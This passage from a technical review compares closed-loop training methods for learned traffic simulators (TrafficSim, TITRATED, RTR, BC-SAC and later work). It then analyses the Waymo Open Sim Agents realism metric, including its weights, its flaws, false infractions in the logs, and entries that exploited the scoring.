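*TrafficSim* (Suo, Regalado and colleagues, 2021) uses one network to plan for all vehicles in a scene together. Like ITRA, it draws random numbers for each vehicle, but ITRA's agents each act on their own draw, whereas TrafficSim's network passes information between the vehicles before turning the numbers into plans. When two cars meet at a junction, the draws can therefore determine that the car on the left goes first and the other waits. If the cars decided independently, each going with probability one half, both would enter the junction a quarter of the time.

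Training runs the simulation for 12 seconds and traces the errors back through all the steps. The loss combines imitation with what Suo and colleagues call common sense, a penalty for collisions:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_t \lambda(t)\,\mathcal{L}^t_{\text{imitation}}+(1-\lambda(t))\,\mathcal{L}^t_{\text{collision}} .$$

The weight $\lambda(t)$ falls steadily from 1 at the start to 0 at eight seconds, when the recording ends. For the last four seconds, only the collision penalty applies. This shift makes sense because once a simulated car has taken a different exit from the recorded one, pulling it back towards the recording doesn't help.

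The system covers each vehicle with five circles and computes the penalty for each pair of vehicles from their two closest circles, one from each vehicle. If the circles' radii are $r_i$ and $r_j$ and their centres are $d$ apart, the penalty is $1-d/(r_i+r_j)$ when they overlap and 0 otherwise. For example, two circles with a radius of 0.9 m and centres 1.35 m apart give a penalty of 0.25. Because the penalty is zero until the circles touch, it hardly discourages close but safe passes. Unlike a simple collision count, it also shrinks as overlapping circles move apart, so the network can use its gradient to learn to reduce the overlap.

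Suo and colleagues tested the parts of the system on recordings from several North American cities, with 15 rollouts per scene. The errors in the table are for whole scenes after eight seconds. Diversity is the average distance between the two most different rollouts, excluding trajectories that leave the permitted lanes or run a red light.

| Training | Planning horizon | Collisions | Min. final error (m) | Mean final error (m) | Diversity (m) |
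|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open loop | 0.5 s | 5.92% | 2.04 | 2.50 | 0.80 |
| Open loop | 5 s | 2.32% | 1.72 | 2.09 | 2.40 |
| Closed loop | 0.5 s | 1.28% | 1.02 | 1.70 | 3.57 |
| Closed loop | 5 s | 0.60% | 1.21 | 1.70 | 2.16 |
| Closed loop with penalty | 5 s | 0.50% | 1.13 | 1.75 | 2.50 |

The penalty reduced collisions by a sixth, lowered the minimum error and raised diversity. The mean error rose by 5 cm, but more varied samples tend to raise it even when they are realistic. The penalty therefore improved the curve, but the differences are small and Suo and colleagues give no margins of error.

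Closed-loop training had a far larger effect. It removed about three quarters of the collisions at either planning horizon and lowered both errors. Lengthening the horizon in closed loop looks more like a trade-off, since it halved the collisions but raised the minimum error by 19 cm and cut diversity by 39%.

The collision rates are per agent over 12 seconds. Only substantial overlaps count as collisions, so two cars of equal size, side by side, have to overlap by at least 18% of their width. Suo and colleagues chose this threshold because the rectangles recorded for the vehicles are slightly larger than the vehicles themselves.

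They also tried changing the trained model's samples during simulation. Drawing new plans when a collision was imminent lowered the collision rate from 0.50% to 0.33%, and neither this nor a second method changed the errors. The second method, adjusting the random numbers to reduce the predicted overlap, lowered the rate to 0.12%, a drop of 0.38 percentage points compared with 0.10 for the training penalty. Traffic violations rose from 2.77% to 3.00%, perhaps because some cars left their lane to avoid others.

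In another test, Suo and colleagues trained a planner on about 15,000 simulated examples and evaluated it on real scenes. Its average error was 4.52 m, compared with 4.85 m for a planner trained on the same amount of real data, and its collision rate was about the same. Planners trained on data from the other simulators had errors of 5.19 to 10.49 m. This suggests that the simulated driving was close to real driving, although getting rare manoeuvres right does little to reduce displacement error.

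### TITRATED: retraining on clean rollouts

TrafficSim learned from roads with recordings, but developers often need traffic on a map where nobody has recorded any. A model such as ITRA makes more mistakes there if the road layout is unfamiliar. Lioutas, Scibior and Wood (2022), in *TITRATED*, adapted ITRA to such maps. Their method has three steps:

1. ITRA drives on the new map, and the system samples rollouts for each starting scene.
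2. The system keeps rollouts without collisions or road departures. If it finds none for a scene, it discards the scene.
3. ITRA trains on the kept rollouts as if they were recordings, with additional penalties for overlapping another vehicle and for leaving the road.

The second step is the filter from the previous experiments, and the third trains the model to directly produce outputs like those the filter selects. Without the extra penalties, and with enough data, retraining would give the same distribution as exact filtering.

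On maps from the open-source driving simulator CARLA, the method reduced the infraction rate by 76% to 86%. Lioutas and colleagues also present evidence that more computation or a better search for clean rollouts would reduce infractions further. A better search might help because it would discard fewer scenes. If retraining removes 90% of infractions in the kinds of scenes that it covers and none in the others, discarding a share $D$ of the scenes leaves $0.1+0.9D$ of the infractions. The model also gets no examples from the discarded scenes, which are the ones that ITRA handles worst.

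No human recordings exist for these maps, so displacement error can't be measured on them. It is therefore unclear whether the lower infraction rate came with a higher displacement error. Training on ITRA's own rollouts also can't correct unrealistic driving that causes no infraction.

### RTR: imitation with reinforcement learning

*Learning Realistic Traffic Agents in Closed-loop* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) added practice in deliberately designed emergencies, which neither earlier method included. Researchers at Waabi, a self-driving company, built the system, called Reinforcing Traffic Rules (RTR). They used highway recordings, divided into 465 clips for training and 115 for testing, each 20 seconds long. Safety engineers also designed 25 types of difficult situation, such as a car cutting in or braking hard, from which the system generated 333 scenes.

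RTR looks for the model $q$ with the smallest reverse KL divergence from the human distribution $p$, subject to having no infractions. In practice, a fixed weight $\lambda$ replaces the strict condition:

$$\min_q\; \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{q}[R],$$

where $R$ is −1 for an infraction and 0 otherwise. If the model were fully flexible, the solution would be $q\propto p\,e^{\lambda R}$, the same softened filter that CriticSMC approximates.

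In practice, the formula for $p$ is unknown, so Zhang and colleagues replace $-\log p$ with the distance between the simulated and recorded paths. They also leave out the part of the KL divergence that rewards spread, which reduces the imitation term to a mean error that favours a single path. They found that the network's average action worked well without sampling, and they did not measure diversity.

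The imitation term applies only to ordinary scenes, because nobody recorded a human response to the designed ones. In the designed scenes, the model learns by trial and error, with a separate penalty for each car. A simulation ends at the first infraction.

The collision and off-road figures below are shares of agents, and the error is the distance from the recorded position after five seconds. The first two rows show models trained only by imitation, one step at a time in the first row and in closed loop in the second.

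| Method | Collisions | Off-road | Collisions, difficult scenes | Final error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, open loop | 22.13% | 58.68% | 17.00% | 4.50 |
| Imitation, closed loop | 0.89% | 2.48% | 12.13% | 4.98 |
| Reinforcement only | 0.23% | 0.20% | 4.26% | 56.92 |
| Reinforcement, with a speed reward | 1.50% | 1.01% | 6.95% | 21.29 |
| RTR | 0.38% | 0.20% | 3.61% | 5.16 |

Reinforcement learning alone avoided collisions by braking, which explains its displacement error of 57 m. Adding a reward for driving at the speed limit reduced the error, but it was still four times RTR's.

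Compared with closed-loop imitation, RTR had 92% fewer road departures and 70% fewer collisions in difficult scenes. Its final displacement error was 0.18 m higher, a difference smaller than the margin of error. RTR therefore achieved a better trade-off between collisions and displacement error. The drop in collisions in ordinary scenes, from 0.89% to 0.38%, is less certain because the margins of error overlap.

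Open-loop imitation had the lowest final error in the table even though more than half of its agents left the road. On a highway, the final error mostly reflects small differences in speed. Zhang and colleagues also measured sideways error separately, which matters more for safety than the same error along the road. RTR had the lowest sideways error at 0.61 m, compared with 0.66 m for closed-loop imitation and 1.84 m for open-loop imitation.

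RTR matched either the speeds or the lane positions in recorded driving less well than closed-loop imitation did. In the main results, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between simulated and recorded speeds rose from 0.23 with imitation to 0.33 with RTR. Another table lists RTR's 0.33 under position within the lane and gives a lower figure for speed, so one of the tables probably has its columns swapped.

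Zhang and colleagues varied the penalty weight $\lambda$ from 1 to 10, with difficult scenes making up half of the training set. Ordinary collisions ranged from 0.38% to 0.52% and the final error from 5.10 to 5.50 m, with the lowest error at the highest weight. These differences are mostly within the margins of error, so there is no clear trend, but RTR works over a wide range of weights. Zhang and colleagues list the imitation baseline's error in this comparison as 4.50 m, apparently copying the open-loop figure by mistake. If 4.50 m were correct, RTR would raise the error by 15% instead of 4%.

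The share of difficult scenes had a clearer effect. Raising it from 30% to 70% reduced collisions in difficult scenes from 4.12% to 3.51% but increased the ordinary final error from 5.20 to 6.10 m, a move along the trade-off curve between collisions and error.

Another experiment varied the training scenes. When the model trained only on ordinary scenes, the penalty still reduced the collision rate in ordinary scenes to 0.38%, but 9.60% of agents collided in difficult ones. Adding recorded scenes in which the imitation model had failed reduced this only to 9.04%. The designed scenes reduced it to 3.61%. A model evidently learns little from a collision penalty if its training scenes seldom require it to avoid a collision.

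Zhang and colleagues also tried keeping the model close to a frozen copy of the imitation model instead of to the recordings. Collision rates stayed similar, but the final error rose to between 15 and 26 m. They concluded that staying close to the frozen model worked less well than staying close to the recordings because the frozen model had faults.

In one test, a prediction model was trained on each method's simulations of 589 scenes, then evaluated on how well it predicted 118 real clips. This test did not compare the simulations with the log directly.

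| Simulator that produced the training data | Final prediction error (m) | Sideways error (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, open loop | 2.44 | 0.90 |
| Imitation, closed loop | 1.75 | 0.28 |
| Reinforcement only | 15.42 | 0.32 |
| RTR | 1.58 | 0.27 |

The predictor trained on RTR's data was the best, with a final error 10% lower than the one trained on data from closed-loop imitation. This is good evidence that the penalty did not make ordinary driving less realistic. The sideways errors were nearly equal, so the gain came from better predictions of movement along the road. Zhang and colleagues did not train a predictor on real recordings, so their test ranks the simulators but does not measure how close the best one came to real data.

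*Analyzing Closed-loop Training Techniques for Realistic Traffic Agent Models* (2024), a later comparison of training methods for highway traffic, also found that closed-loop training has a large advantage. It warns that a reinforcement signal "can destroy realism", as it did in the rows without imitation above.

### Penalising a planner in difficult scenes

*Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) applied the same combination to a planner, using more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. The planner drove one car for ten seconds while the surrounding traffic replayed its recorded motion. The paper's method, BC-SAC, is Soft Actor-Critic with an added term for imitating the recorded actions. Soft Actor-Critic is the reinforcement learning method that failed without a human model in the CriticSMC experiments.

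The penalty starts when the car comes within 1 m of another vehicle or the road edge, and it grows as the gap shrinks. A car that passes a parked van with a gap of 0.4 m therefore incurs a penalty of 0.6 at every time step, even though people often drive that close. Lu and colleagues chose this design because it led to fewer failures than penalising only actual infractions.

A separate model ranked scenes by how likely a planner was to have a collision or near miss in them. The table shows the share of scenes with a collision or road departure after training on the hardest 10%. Progress is the distance covered along the route as a share of the human driver's.

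| Method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | All scenes | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop imitation | 5.79% | 3.45% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement only | 4.33% | 4.11% | 5.60% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.01% | 2.81% | 88% |

In the paper's best-known result, BC-SAC failed 38% less often than closed-loop imitation on the hardest 1% of scenes. Over all scenes, it failed slightly more often, although the difference is about as large as the variation between training runs. It also covered 9 percentage points less of the route. BC-SAC thus traded progress for safety in difficult scenes. Adding a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without a major loss of safety, which suggests that the first version had not yet reached the best available trade-off between the two.

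Replay probably made BC-SAC look worse than it was. Lu and colleagues sampled 40 failures each from BC-SAC and closed-loop imitation and sorted them by cause. In 15 of BC-SAC's failures, a replayed vehicle hit the planner after the planner had departed from the log, compared with 6 for closed-loop imitation. BC-SAC had fewer sideswipes (8 compared with 16) and fewer road departures (2 compared with 8). But it had 7 collisions after entering the wrong lane or merging badly, while the imitation planner had none, and BC-SAC's reward contained no rule about lanes.

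The 38% figure also does not apply to simulated traffic, because the experiment trained one cautious driver among recorded drivers. Driving more cautiously than people can be reasonable for a planner, but it is unrealistic for a simulated agent.

### What newer work keeps and drops

Researchers still use closed-loop training, and some still train simulators with explicit penalties. Liang and colleagues, for example, penalise infractions in the model's own rollouts while keeping a loss on recorded driving. They argue that recordings show only permissible behaviour, so imitation never directly teaches a model what to avoid, and they cite evidence that more data alone does not eliminate violations.

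Newer methods adjust the penalty weight during training instead of fixing it. Liang and colleagues set the weight to the ratio of the imitation loss to the infraction loss, so the penalty keeps its influence as infractions become rare. If the average infraction loss falls to a tenth while the imitation loss stays the same, the weight rises tenfold. *MRIC* (2024) also adjusts its penalties during training, and reports better results than earlier methods on the Waymo data for collisions, minimum error and diversity together.

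*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) randomly varies the penalties for collisions and for hitting the road border, so that some agents learn to be more careful than others. Both penalties rise with speed and are twice as high at 10 m/s as at standstill.

Prediction models also continue to use extra loss terms. *A Multi-Loss Strategy for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (2024) adds terms for staying on the road, following its direction and keeping predictions varied. Best-of-K training corrects only the prediction closest to the log, so the others may run off the road without penalty. In *Digital-Twin Losses for Lane-Compliant Trajectory Prediction at Urban Intersections* (2026), a diversity term gave no useful guidance because it penalised similar predictions even when the situations were similar. The study kept its lane and collision terms but dropped the diversity term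 from its main comparison.

Few later models directly followed TrafficSim in treating the whole scene jointly. *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (2025) names it as the only earlier closed-loop simulator that learned such a model. Latent variables remain in use, for example in *On Learning Closed-Loop Probabilistic Multi-Agent Simulator* (2025), which has one for each agent's driving style and another for its intentions.

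In *RLFTSim*, Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence against simple penalties. They fine-tuned a small version of SMART, which was already close to the best published results, with different rewards. Penalising only collisions and road departures lowered the Waymo benchmark's combined realism score from 0.7804 to 0.7786 and raised the minimum ADE by 3.4%, from 1.302 to 1.346 m. Adding displacement error to the reward left the realism score practically unchanged at 0.7803 and limited the rise in minimum ADE to 2.3%.

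Ahmadi and colleagues report that these rewards traded higher displacement error for improvements in the quantities they targeted. Part of the higher error may come from fine-tuning itself, because every reward they tried raised the minimum ADE by at least 1%, even the one based on minimum ADE. The score for how agents use the road also fell, from 0.9167 to 0.9117, although the reward penalised leaving the road. The agents may have kept further from the edge than people do.

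TrafficSim and RTR improved models that had much more to gain from a penalty, and RTR also trained its model on difficult scenes. Penalising infractions alone seems to add little realism to a strong simulator tested on ordinary traffic. Ahmadi and colleagues and *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) therefore base their rewards on the realism score.

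## The Waymo simulation benchmark and its realism score

The realism score that Ahmadi and colleagues used as a reward comes from a public competition, the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* that they set it up because research groups had no common way to evaluate simulated traffic. Most reported some form of collision rate, but combined it with different measures of accuracy, diversity or progress.

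For each test scene, entrants receive a map and about one second of recorded motion. They simulate the next eight seconds 32 times, at ten steps a second. The simulation covers every car, cyclist and pedestrian present at the start, up to 128, and leaves out any that appear later.

The benchmark requires the simulator to run in closed loop, with a new decision at every step. It also requires the model that drives the automated vehicle to be separate from the model of the other traffic, so that a different planner could replace it. Both rules are hard to enforce because entrants run their own simulators and upload only the trajectories. In 2023 the organisers checked compliance by reading the teams' reports, and several entries did not fully comply.

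### From 32 rollouts to one score

Ideally, the benchmark would measure how probable the logged future is under the simulator. Many simulators can produce samples but cannot compute their probability, and 32 samples are far too few to estimate the probability of a whole scene. The benchmark therefore compares simple features, such as speed, one agent at a time:

1. It measures the agent's speed at all 80 steps of all 32 rollouts, which gives 2,560 values.
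2. It sorts these values into fixed bins. The share of values in a bin is the simulator's probability for that bin.
3. For each step of the log, it looks up the probability of the bin that contains the recorded speed.
4. It takes the geometric mean of these probabilities.

In symbols, the likelihood of feature $j$ for agent $a$ and the final score, the realism meta-metric (RMM), are

$$m_{a,j}=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \hat p_{a,j}\big(f_j(y_{a,t})\big)\Big),\qquad \mathrm{RMM}=\sum_j w_j\,\overline{m}_j ,$$

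where $f_j(y_{a,t})$ is the logged value at step $t$, $\hat p_{a,j}$ is the histogram, $\overline{m}_j$ is the average over agents and scenes, and $w_j$ is the feature's weight. Montali and colleagues print the formula with an extra division by the number of features, but their published scores leave it out.

The histogram ignores the order of events. Montali and colleagues chose this so that a simulated car can brake a second later than the recorded one without a penalty. As a result, even an exact copy of the log scores below 1. A car that holds a steady speed can reach a likelihood of 1 for that feature, but a car that spends equal time in four speed bins can reach only 0.25. Fauth (2025) criticises this in *Evaluating Traffic and Scenario Generation using Fidelity and Diversity Metrics* because scenes with complicated motion have a lower maximum score than simple ones.

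For collisions and road departures, the current version records only whether the event happened at any point in a rollout. The likelihood is the share of the 32 rollouts that match the log. If a simulated car collides in two rollouts and the recorded car did not collide, the collision likelihood is 30/32, or 0.94. If a measurement error makes the recorded car overlap its neighbour, only the two colliding rollouts match the log, so the likelihood is 2/32, or 0.06, and a simulator with no collisions would score almost zero for this car.

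Now let $c$ be the share of rollouts with a collision and $\varepsilon$ the probability that the log contains one. If nothing in the scene indicates which logs do, the expected likelihood is

$$(1-\varepsilon)(1-c)+\varepsilon c = 1-\varepsilon-(1-2\varepsilon)\,c .$$

This score is highest at $c=0$ as long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half. With $\varepsilon=4\%$, a simulator that never collides scores 0.96, and one that matches the log's collision rate exactly scores 0.92. This component is not a proper scoring rule in the sense used earlier, because a simulator scores best by always producing the more likely outcome, even though Waymo presents the benchmark as a test of whether two distributions match.

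### Weights and rule changes

The first version of the realism score had nine features and gave collisions and road departures twice the weight of the others. The 2023 scores correspond to weights of 0.18 for each of those two features and 0.09 for each of the other seven, which add up to 0.99. Fauth lists the 2025 weights and bins.

| Feature | Weight, 2023 | Weight, 2025 | Histogram, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
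| Speed | 0.09 | 0.05 | 10 bins, 0 to 25 m/s |
| Acceleration | 0.09 | 0.05 | 11 bins, −12 to 12 m/s² |
| Turning rate | 0.09 | 0.05 | 11 bins, −0.628 to 0.628 rad/s |
| Change in turning rate | 0.09 | 0.05 | 11 bins, −3.14 to 3.14 rad/s² |
| Distance to nearest object | 0.09 | 0.10 | 10 bins, −5 to 40 m |
| Time to collision | 0.09 | 0.10 | 10 bins, 0 to 5 s |
| Collision | 0.18 | 0.25 | yes or no |
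| Distance to road edge | 0.09 | 0.05 | 10 bins, −20 to 40 m |
| Road departure | 0.18 | 0.25 | yes or no |
| Running a red light | none | 0.05 | yes or no |

The scoring has changed several times:

- **December 2023.** Waymo corrected its detection of collisions and road departures. Waymo's *Sim Agents (v0)* keeps the original competition results on a separate leaderboard.
- **By 2025.** According to Waymo's *Sim Agents*, the benchmark now smooths speeds and accelerations before scoring them. It also treats road users as capsules with rounded ends instead of rectangles when it checks for collisions.
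- **2025.** Waymo added the red-light feature and restricted time to collision to vehicles.
- **2026.** Waymo's *Challenges* announces no formal competition for the year but keeps the leaderboards open, so the 2025 rules still apply.

Scores from different versions are therefore not comparable. MTR+++, the 2023 runner-up, scored 0.4697 in *The 2nd Place Solution for 2023 Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Qian, Xiu and Tian, 2023). After the December correction its score was 0.608, mainly because its collision likelihood rose from 0.41 to 0.86 and its off-road likelihood from 0.58 to 0.90. The later changes had smaller effects. In *Do LLM Modules Generalize?*, Wang and colleagues expected 2024 scores to rise by 0.014 under the 2025 rules.

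The bins are wide. One of the bins for distance to the nearest object runs from −0.5 to 4 m, so a driver who passes a parked van with 0.4 m to spare falls in the same bin as one who leaves 2 m. A model could become much too cautious in narrow streets without losing points on this feature.

The weights also determine how much variety adds to the score. At the fork used earlier, 30% of drivers turn right. If the turn takes three of the eight seconds, a simulator that never turns has a turning-rate likelihood of 1 when the logged driver goes straight and nearly 0 when the logged driver turns, which averages 0.70. A simulator that turns in 30% of its rollouts averages 0.74. Because turning rate has a weight of 0.05, including the turn adds only about 0.002 to the score. Even if the likelihoods of all seven histogram features rose by as much, the score would rise by only 0.02. Each colliding rollout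 out of 32 lowers the car's score by 0.008, so a change that removed the turn along with three colliding rollouts would raise it.

### Why not simply use collision rate or ADE?

Montali and colleagues argue that the simpler measures, collision rate and ADE, can misjudge realism. A simulator can bring its collision rate to zero by never moving any agent. A realistic simulator can still have a large ADE, because a driver usually has several realistic options and the log contains only one.

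The first argument also applies in part to the benchmark's own score. If every agent stood still, the simulator would match any infraction-free log on collisions, road departures and red lights, which have a combined weight of 0.55 under the 2025 weights. By comparison, agents that continue at constant velocity score 0.3985 in total, according to *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026). Motionless traffic would lose most of the points for speed and acceleration, but those two features now have a combined weight of only 0.10.

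The results of the 2023 competition support the second argument. The table uses the corrected scoring of December 2023. Wayformer is an existing motion predictor that the organisers turned into a simulator, and the rates in hertz are the number of new plans it made per second.

| Entry | Mean ADE (m) | minADE₃₂ (m) | Collision likelihood | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the log | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.722 |
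| MVTE (winner) | 3.86 | 1.67 | 0.893 | 0.645 |
| MVTA | 3.93 | 1.87 | 0.875 | 0.636 |
| MTR+++ | 2.13 | 1.68 | 0.861 | 0.608 |
| Wayformer, identical samples, 2 Hz | 2.50 | 2.50 | 0.870 | 0.575 |
| CAD | 3.33 | 2.31 | 0.568 | 0.531 |
| Wayformer, varied samples, 10 Hz | 6.87 | 5.76 | 0.635 | 0.421 |
| Wayformer, identical samples, 10 Hz | 6.82 | 6.82 | 0.449 | 0.338 |
| Constant velocity | 7.92 | 7.92 | 0.345 | 0.287 |

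MTR+++ had a mean ADE 45% lower than MVTE's, but it also had a lower realism score. Their minimum errors (minADE) were almost equal, so each model's best rollout was about equally close to the log, but MVTE's other rollouts were further from it on average. A ranking by mean ADE would have put MTR+++ well ahead of MVTE, as expected from a measure that favours a single path. Across all entries, Montali and colleagues found that realism scores tended to be higher when minADE was lower, but found no such pattern for mean ADE.

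The four motion features account for about 59% of the gap between the two scores, so variety was not the main source of MVTE's lead. Acceleration alone accounts for more than a quarter of the gap, and collisions and road departures contribute 22%. MVTE and its sibling MVTA were the only methods trained in closed loop, and MVTE's design drew on TrafficSim. Entries trained in open loop did badly when they replanned often, so in 2023 they scored highest by replanning less often than the rules required. Wayformer's score with identical samples fell by 41% when it replanned ten times a second instead of twice. The minimum error of Qian and colleagues' system rose from 2.2 to 8.9 m when it went from one plan every two seconds to ten a second.

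### How much the score rewards variety

Montali and colleagues use the Wayformer results to support their conclusion that their score rewards variety. One version follows each agent's most likely path in all 32 rollouts, and the other draws paths according to their probabilities. When both replanned ten times a second, the identical rollouts scored 0.338 and the varied ones 0.421, which is 25% higher. The best version with identical rollouts scored 0.575, but it replanned at a different rate from the varied one, so comparing those two does not show that variety lowers the score.

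The text of the paper gives the gain as 11%, but the table shows 25%. The text cites a separate chart for the 11%, which most likely compares versions that replanned twice a second. The table lists no varied version at that rate, but an 11% gain over 0.575 would give about 0.64, close to the winner's score. Qian and colleagues found a similar gain with MTR+++, which plans once every two seconds. Their score rose by 10%, from 0.4336 to 0.4753, when they replaced 32 copies of one simulation with simulations from 32 versions of their model.

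The gain at ten plans a second is weak evidence about variety itself, because collisions and road departures account for 63% of it. If the 2023 version averaged these features over agents as the current one does, their scores depend only on the total number of rollouts that agree with the log, not on how collisions are spread across rollouts. In that case, Wayformer's varied samples must have had fewer infractions, perhaps because repeatedly following the single most likely path led cars to collide or leave the road. The results for MTR+++ are better evidence, since its minimum error also fell, from 2.18 to 1.76 m.

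### Entries that pruned collisions

Two of the three prize-winning entries of 2023 included a step to remove collisions. In MTR+++, that step comes after the motion predictor has proposed six paths for each agent. With ten agents there are about 60 million ways to combine these paths, so the system searches for an acceptable one:

1. It marks two paths as conflicting if the agents' centres come closer than the average of the two agents' widths.
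2. It starts with every agent's most likely path and keeps this combination if no pair conflicts.
3. Otherwise, it tries other paths until it finds a combination without conflicts, or settles for one in which at least 95% of pairs are free of them.
4. The agents follow the chosen paths for two seconds, and the process starts again.

Starting with the most likely paths helps to explain the low mean ADE, because the rollouts stay near the main mode.

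On 287 validation scenes, Qian and colleagues compared this search with always taking the most likely paths. The search raised the score from 0.4743 to 0.4753 and lowered the minimum error from 1.7560 to 1.7554 m. Using 32 versions of the model instead of one had raised the score about 40 times as much. The search for collision-free combinations therefore contributed little to MTR+++'s second place.

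The small effect does not show that removing collisions is useless. The search compares the distance between the cars' centres with their widths, so two cars in the same lane, each 4.5 m long and 2 m wide, can overlap by up to 2.5 m without the search detecting a conflict. Qian and colleagues also used the original scoring, before Waymo corrected its collision detection, and did not report how many collisions the search removed.

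CAD, which came third, used a form of rejection sampling. *Collision Avoidance Detour for Multi-Agent Trajectory Forecasting* (Chiu and Smith, 2023) describes how it draws a complete eight-second path for each agent, checks for collisions and redraws all the paths if it finds one, up to ten times. But it counts a collision only if two centres come within 0.1 m of each other. Cars approaching each other at 10 m/s move 1 m closer between checks, so they can pass through each other undetected. CAD's collision likelihood of 0.568 was far below that of Wayformer at two plans a second, which had no pruning. Chiu and Smith had also trained their predictor on only a fifth of the data, so the result is weak evidence about pruning in general.

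A more thorough search had a larger effect. Wang and colleagues drew extra rollouts from their own simulator and selected the safest. This raised the realism score from 0.724 to 0.758 and cut the off-road rate from 15.3% to 5.2%, but it increased the time per scene from 0.7 to 7.6 seconds. The collision rate fell only from 12.4% to 11.5%, yet most of the gain in realism came from the features that describe interactions between agents, which suggests that the search also changed the distances between vehicles.

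Montali and colleagues object that pruning removes real behaviour. Real drivers get distracted and have close calls and collisions, and a poor planner should sometimes collide with simulated traffic. They add that pruning can hide the planner's own mistakes. The objection carries little weight for collisions in ordinary eight-second scenes, because human drivers so rarely crash in them that pruning removes almost no real behaviour. It matters more for close calls, which are much more common and may disappear when a search selects the safest rollout. The rule in MTR+++ keeps close calls, since two cars can pass side by side with a small gap without counting as a conflict. As Montali and colleagues acknowledge, the Waymo data contain few such rare events, so the benchmark could hardly detect their loss.

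### When the log is wrong

Wang and colleagues found a validation scene in which the log wrongly shows a car crossing the edge of the road. They compared their model after imitation training with a version fine-tuned by reinforcement learning and one that searched for safe rollouts.

| Version | Off-road rate | Off-road likelihood | Realism score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.7% | 0.771 | 0.700 |
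| Reinforcement learning | 0.5% | 0.176 | 0.550 |
| Search for safe rollouts | 0.5% | 0.176 | 0.548 |

The version that left the road most often scored highest. The off-road likelihoods differ by 0.595, which at a weight of 0.25 contributes 0.149, nearly all of the difference in realism. Wang and colleagues found false road departures in about 6% of scenes. If each lowered a safe simulator's score as much as this one, its average score would fall by about 0.009. They reported that the organisers intended to revise the scoring for 2025, but the two metric changes Waymo lists for that year concern red lights and time to collision and do not address the problem.

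In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse counted such errors in 5,000 random training scenes, considering only the agents that the dataset marks for prediction. Of these agents' logged trajectories, 4.2% contained a collision and 16.3% a road departure. Cornelisse then scored a hypothetical perfect driver, which copied the log exactly but had all its collision and off-road flags set to "no". It scored 0.72, which would have placed it 35th of 36 on the leaderboard.

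That ranking probably exaggerates the problem. Each type of flag has a weight of 0.25, so clearing the flags should lower the score by about $0.25\times(0.042+0.163)=0.05$ on average. An exact copy that kept its false infractions would then have scored about 0.77 on the same scenes. No simulator can beat an exact copy on the same scenes, yet the best leaderboard entries score above 0.78. So Cornelisse's scenes or open-source version of the metric must have produced lower scores than the official test. A drop of 0.05 is still large compared with the differences between leading entries.

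In another experiment, Cornelisse added artificial collisions to copies of logs without infractions. The unaltered copies scored 0.82. Adding one collision to each of the 32 rollouts lowered the score to 0.57, but adding a collision at every time step of a single rollout left it near 0.82. The benchmark thus counts a brief contact and eight seconds of continuous overlap as the same event. When the collision happens has no effect either. If the log contains a false collision in its first second, a simulated car that collides throughout every rollout scores higher than one that never collides.

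Cornelisse concludes that safety and human likeness should be measured separately, and that collisions and road departures should be treated as hard constraints. These constraints fit the crash records for ordinary driving, but they would be wrong for a simulator meant to reproduce the emergencies in which people crash.

A simulator can gain from false infractions in the main benchmark only if it can predict where they occur. Sometimes it can. Wang and colleagues mention maps that leave out the entrances to parking areas, so that every car that turns in appears to leave the road. But in a related Waymo competition, in which entrants generate the starting positions as well as the motion, random collisions can help. It pools all agents in a scene into one histogram and takes the geometric mean over agents, which changes the best strategy. Suppose 4% of the agents in a log overlap and the simulator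 cannot tell which:

| Simulated collision rate | Main benchmark | Scene-generation benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.951 | 0.824 |
| 4% | 0.923 | 0.845 |

Fauth took advantage of this in the 2025 scene-generation competition. Logged scenes with many pedestrians tended to have more collisions, so in scenes with more than four pedestrians, Fauth's system forced every second one to collide. This raised the score from 0.616 to 0.624 on 430 validation scenes. Fauth came third among the four teams that published results, with a system that otherwise relied mostly on simple rules. Fauth suggests removing agents with false collisions from the data and reclassifying parked cars near the road edge. Both corrections would have to cover the test scenes too, or systems could still raise their leaderboard scores by reproducing the errors.

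A model can collide more often than another and still get a higher realism score. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), SMART scored 0.755 and drivers trained mainly by practising against copies of themselves scored 0.725, although SMART collided more often. SMART had learned from 52 days of human driving, so it should do better on a measure of similarity to human logs.

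Another weakness is that the benchmark scores only some of the simulated agents, about 2 to 15 per scene according to Fauth. CAD exploited this by moving most of the unscored agents at constant velocity with a little noise. In *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, Wang and colleagues therefore report infractions for all moving agents alongside the benchmark score.

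### Separate measures of fidelity and coverage

A single score cannot distinguish a simulator that produces unrealistic driving from one that leaves out realistic driving. Researchers who evaluate image generators often use two measures to separate these problems. Fidelity, or precision, measures whether generated samples resemble real ones, while coverage, or recall, measures whether they include the full range of real ones. Fauth applied both measures to traffic.

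The method describes each trajectory by the smallest and largest values of the benchmark's ten features. It then surrounds every recorded trajectory with a sphere in this feature space. In the version that Fauth used for the main results, all spheres have the same radius $R$, which is 1.2 times the average distance from a recorded trajectory to its fourth-nearest neighbour. A simulated trajectory $x$ receives the score

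$$s(x)=1-\prod_{y}\Big(1-\max\big(0,\;1-\lVert x-y\rVert/R\big)\Big),$$

where $y$ runs over the recorded trajectories. For example, if $x$ lies at half a radius from one recorded trajectory and at 0.8 of a radius from another, the score is $1-0.5\times0.8=0.6$. The average over all simulated trajectories is the fidelity. Coverage uses the same formula with the roles reversed, so it measures how close each recorded trajectory is to the simulated ones.

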